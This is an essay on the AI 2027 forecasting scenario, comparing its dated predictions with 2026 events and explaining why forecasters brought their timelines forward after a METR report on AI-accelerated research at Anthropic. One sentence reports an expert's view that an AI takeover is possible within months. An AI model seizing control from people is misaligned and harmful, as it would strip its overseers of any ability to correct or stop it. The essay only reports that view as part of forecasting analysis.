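AI 2027 gives dates for many of its numerical predictions, so its authors can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August they estimated 70 to 90%. These are self-assessments, and the result depends on which predictions they count.

Some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. They expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They expected the largest AI company to be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. The chapter on mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, did not come true. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also says that the scenario gave its leading company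 much better security than OpenAI or Anthropic has. The scenario was more accurate about how far Chinese models would trail the leaders, predicting six months when Epoch AI's index suggests about four.

### What a scenario adds to a probability

A scenario has to specify the order of events, which a forecast such as "50% by 2029" does not. It might matter a great deal, for example, whether a rival government steals a model before or after that model can do AI research. Writing the events in order also exposes assumptions that don't fit together, such as that a company's models do all its research but its spending on computers never rises. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the AI 2027 team wrote its scenario because it couldn't find a good one that played events all the way through.

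A scenario also gives forecasters early feedback. A bare forecast of "50% by 2029" provides little before 2029, while AI 2027 included dozens of details that could be checked within a year and used to adjust its predicted pace.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. The scenario can still be a useful example of how things might go, but readers who remember it will probably overestimate how likely it is.

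### Why experts moved their dates in November 2026

In early November METR published a heavily redacted report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They call the METR report the biggest reason for their new forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A year before, they had moved their forecast later because they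 expected less of this kind of speed-up. On this measure, progress is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although it is behind on most others.

Others also revised their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Croxton (2026) quotes one expert's admission in the headline, *'I was seriously wrong'*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks people should have revised their forecasts months ago, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working.

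These revisions rest largely on one report about one company, with most of the data missing, so they amount to fewer pieces of evidence than they seem to. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be making progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and much of the surprise would disappear. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted the report's main graph and found that it fits quite well with a one-off jump from a larger family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This explanation is milder than METR's but still includes a real acceleration.

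Even if 1.7 is exactly right, it doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing. By Amdahl's law, AI could produce a 1.7-fold speed-up by making about two-fifths of the research process instantaneous and leaving the rest unchanged. If the remaining three-fifths consisted of choosing good questions and judging results, further acceleration would depend on AI getting better at those tasks.

The evidence on that is mixed. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. But the August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at picking promising experiments, an ability called research taste, on tasks with checkable answers. A forecast of 2027 depends heavily on whether that ability carries over to research where nobody can check the answer quickly.
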